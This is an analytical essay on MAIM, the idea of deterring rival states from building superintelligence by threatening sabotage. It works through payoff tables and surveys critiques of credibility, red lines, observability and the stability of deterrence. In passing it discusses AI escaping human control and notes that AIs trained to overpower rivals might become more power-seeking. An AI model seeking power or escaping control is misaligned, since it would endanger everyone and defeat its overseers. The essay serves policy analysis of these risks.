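| Change to the example | Threatener's net gain from attacking | Chance of attack needed to deter the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 65% |
| Threatener values domination at −80 | 55.6 | 65% |
| Threatener values domination at −2 | −0.6 | 65% |
| Developer values war at 0 | 26.8 | 96% |
| Developer values its own catastrophe at −20 | 26.8 | 75% |
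| An attack stops the project quietly only 30% of the time | 8.4 | 98% |
| The last two changes together | 8.4 | Over 100% |

Enmity makes the threat more credible, because a player that dreads domination gains more by preventing it. But it also makes restraint less attractive to the developer if the rival might build superintelligence instead. Suppose the rival has an even chance of doing so whenever the developer stops, whether by choice or because of an attack. With domination at −40, restraint is worth −23 to the developer and racing into a certain attack about −27, so the developer stops. With domination at −80, restraint is worth −41 and racing −39.5, so it races. The threat therefore has to be mutual, so that the developer can also stop its rival's project and doesn't have to fear that giving up means losing.

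A developer that doesn't mind war has to be almost certain of an attack before it will hold back. It may also be quicker to retaliate. If that raised the chance of war to 40% and cut the chance of quiet success to 40%, attacking would cause an expected loss of 40 and prevent one of only 36.8. The threatener would then do better to leave the project alone.

A threatener that values domination at −2 won't run even a 10% risk of war to avoid it, so its threat of sabotage isn't credible. A state that prefers domination to certain war can credibly threaten sabotage only if the risk of war is low enough, as it is for the threatener in the original example.

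### Why sabotage can deter a builder who welcomes a successor

Warnings about loss of control have little effect on a developer with an owner preference, which minds a catastrophe less when its own system causes it. Suppose new evidence raises the risk of losing control from 10% to 50%. For the original developer, U falls to −30, so it stops without any threat. If the developer values a catastrophe caused by its own system at −20, U is still 10, which is more than the project costs, so it continues.

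The threat of sabotage can stop this developer too. At a 10% risk of losing control, it holds back if an attack is at least 75% likely. Even a developer that valued being replaced by its own AI as highly as victory would hold back if an attack were at least 81% likely, because sabotage would deny it an AI successor as well as victory. A nuclear war would leave no successor either.

If a company is building superintelligence, the threat can also work through its government, which may fear war far more than the company's head does and could order the company to stop.

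However, denial works only if an attack is likely to succeed. If developers protect their data centers so well that an attack has only a 30% chance of stopping the project quietly, the developer with the owner preference races even when it is certain of an attack. Deterrence then fails, and because the threatener still gains by attacking, both states face a 10% risk of war. The original developer would hold back here if it were at least 98% sure of an attack.

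### Would superintelligence let one state dominate the rest?

A state is unlikely to risk war over a rival's AI unless it expects the AI to cause a disaster or let the rival dominate. Researchers call a lead large enough to take control of everyone else a "decisive strategic advantage."

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted this assumption for the sake of argument and used it against people who want the United States to race. They argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap and undermined nuclear deterrents. In that case, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might think a limited attack less dangerous than waiting, even though an attack could lead to nuclear war.

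The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and staff required. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

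*The Manhattan Trap* adds that victory might be worth less to a democracy than it expects. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well, and could use it to seize power. For these reasons, the paper's illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low only because the payoffs put such a low value on victory.

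The same paper shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards Chinese domination as being as bad as human extinction (an enmity of 1), it prefers the 10% risk. A threat of sabotage could reverse this choice if it added more than ten percentage points to the risk of something equally bad, such as nuclear war.

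Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about this kind of reasoning. They recalled the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues quote this passage.

Many critics doubt that a decisive advantage is likely. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state might also need a very long lead to gain such an advantage. Wildeford noted that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

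*Against racing to AGI* answers that a very fast recursion would also make loss of control more likely, and that no state would have the advantage if control were lost. That weakens the case for racing, but it doesn't remove the motive for sabotage. Suppose superintelligence brought no domination in the earlier example. L would be 10 at a 10% risk of losing control, which is too low to make an attack worthwhile, but a 20% risk would raise L to 20, which is high enough. If the threatener valued catastrophe at −50 instead of −100, it would no longer attack at 20%. The less a state fears domination, the more its willingness to stop a reckless rival depends on how much it fears catastrophe.

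*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for the whole argument, with the United States as the developer and China as the threatener. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If so, he thinks China would be 60% likely to carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thinks the United States would be 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war.

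Multiplying these figures, which are one researcher's judgments, gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. It also gives about a 17% chance that coercion fails because China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That failure could lead to war or just to more racing in better-protected data centers.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state defeat its rivals while suffering almost no harm. If superintelligence could disable most but not all of China's nuclear weapons, the United States could win a war and still lose cities. It might then leave China alone, and China would have less reason to attack. But an American promise to leave China alone would be hard to believe, because little could stop the United States from breaking that promise once it had the advantage.

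### Red lines and mistaken attacks

To avoid an attack, a developer has to know what would provoke one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, holds that deterrence needs a clear red line, a response and a credible commitment to carry it out. It concludes that MAIM in its original form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. One problem is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

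Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have never specified exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

This comparison is limited because taking down a power grid is a single act with an uncertain payoff, while a developer automates research gradually and might gain a great deal from it. Delaney mentions that the United States might expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. He also lists the reply that the threatening state can make its red lines known by starting with mild sabotage.

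Rivals also have to find out what a developer is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing power than they expected. In the numerical example, to be deterred, the developer must believe there is at least a 65% chance that its rival will notice and attack in time, or 75% if it has an owner preference. If important advances are easy to hide, the perceived chance may not reach those levels.

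A threatener could also make the opposite mistake and attack a developer that is holding back. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that China was close to superintelligence. False alarms weaken deterrence, because a developer gains less by holding back if its rival might attack anyway. In the example where attacks have only a 30% chance of quiet success, racing when an attack is certain is worth −0.4 to the original developer. A 5% chance of being attacked by mistake while holding back would give it an expected loss of 0.5 from war damage, which is enough to make racing more attractive.

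Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so attacks first. This resembles Ellsberg's problem of preemption. Better inspection would help by making both sides less afraid of a surprise attack.

Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't need to use missiles. But spies who can monitor a project may also be able to steal its results. Katzke and Futerman saw this as a dilemma for a country that wants to win, because rivals can keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they can't. Theft could make MAIM more stable, since a rival that can keep up has less to fear, but it would also spread dangerous AI to another developer, possibly a less careful one.

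### Would the threat work, and for how long?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. We can't infer from China's calls for human control of AI whether it would take that risk.

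The developer also has to believe the threat. As *Against racing to AGI* puts it, leaders "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Trump has said that AI won't escape human control. An American president who believes this might not understand why China would risk a war to stop its development, and could mistake a sincere Chinese warning for a bluff.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a developer loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. In the model, this holds if sabotage carries no risk of war and the project costs nothing. Continuing then can't leave the developer worse off than halting, so it goes ahead unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Real projects cost billions of dollars, but a government that expected to dominate the world might consider that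 a small price.

In reply, defenders of MAIM argue that sabotage would still be useful because it would force a determined developer to spend resources on protection and could steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. This is a weaker claim, since the threatener would be slowing a race it had failed to deter. The threatener would also have to keep attacking, and each attack would carry some risk of war.

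Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will make giant data centers less necessary, which would leave saboteurs without obvious targets. If developers also became resistant to cyberattacks, their rivals would have to rely on threats of missile strikes. The paper reaches no conclusion about whether a deterrence regime or an unrestricted race would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

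Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a stopgap, meant to delay superintelligence for some years until states can verify a more stable arrangement. They think states will accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage. Katzke and Futerman also want verification, but they think fear of the race itself should be enough to make states agree. They also think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Sabotage could restrain some governments that don't put survival first, but only while their projects remain vulnerable to it.

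The delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. It could also encourage states to train AIs to overpower their rivals. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that this training might make the AIs more likely to seek power. A developer with an owner preference has less reason than others to spend the extra time on safety. If it spends the time protecting its data centers instead, sabotage may no longer deter it when the delay ends.
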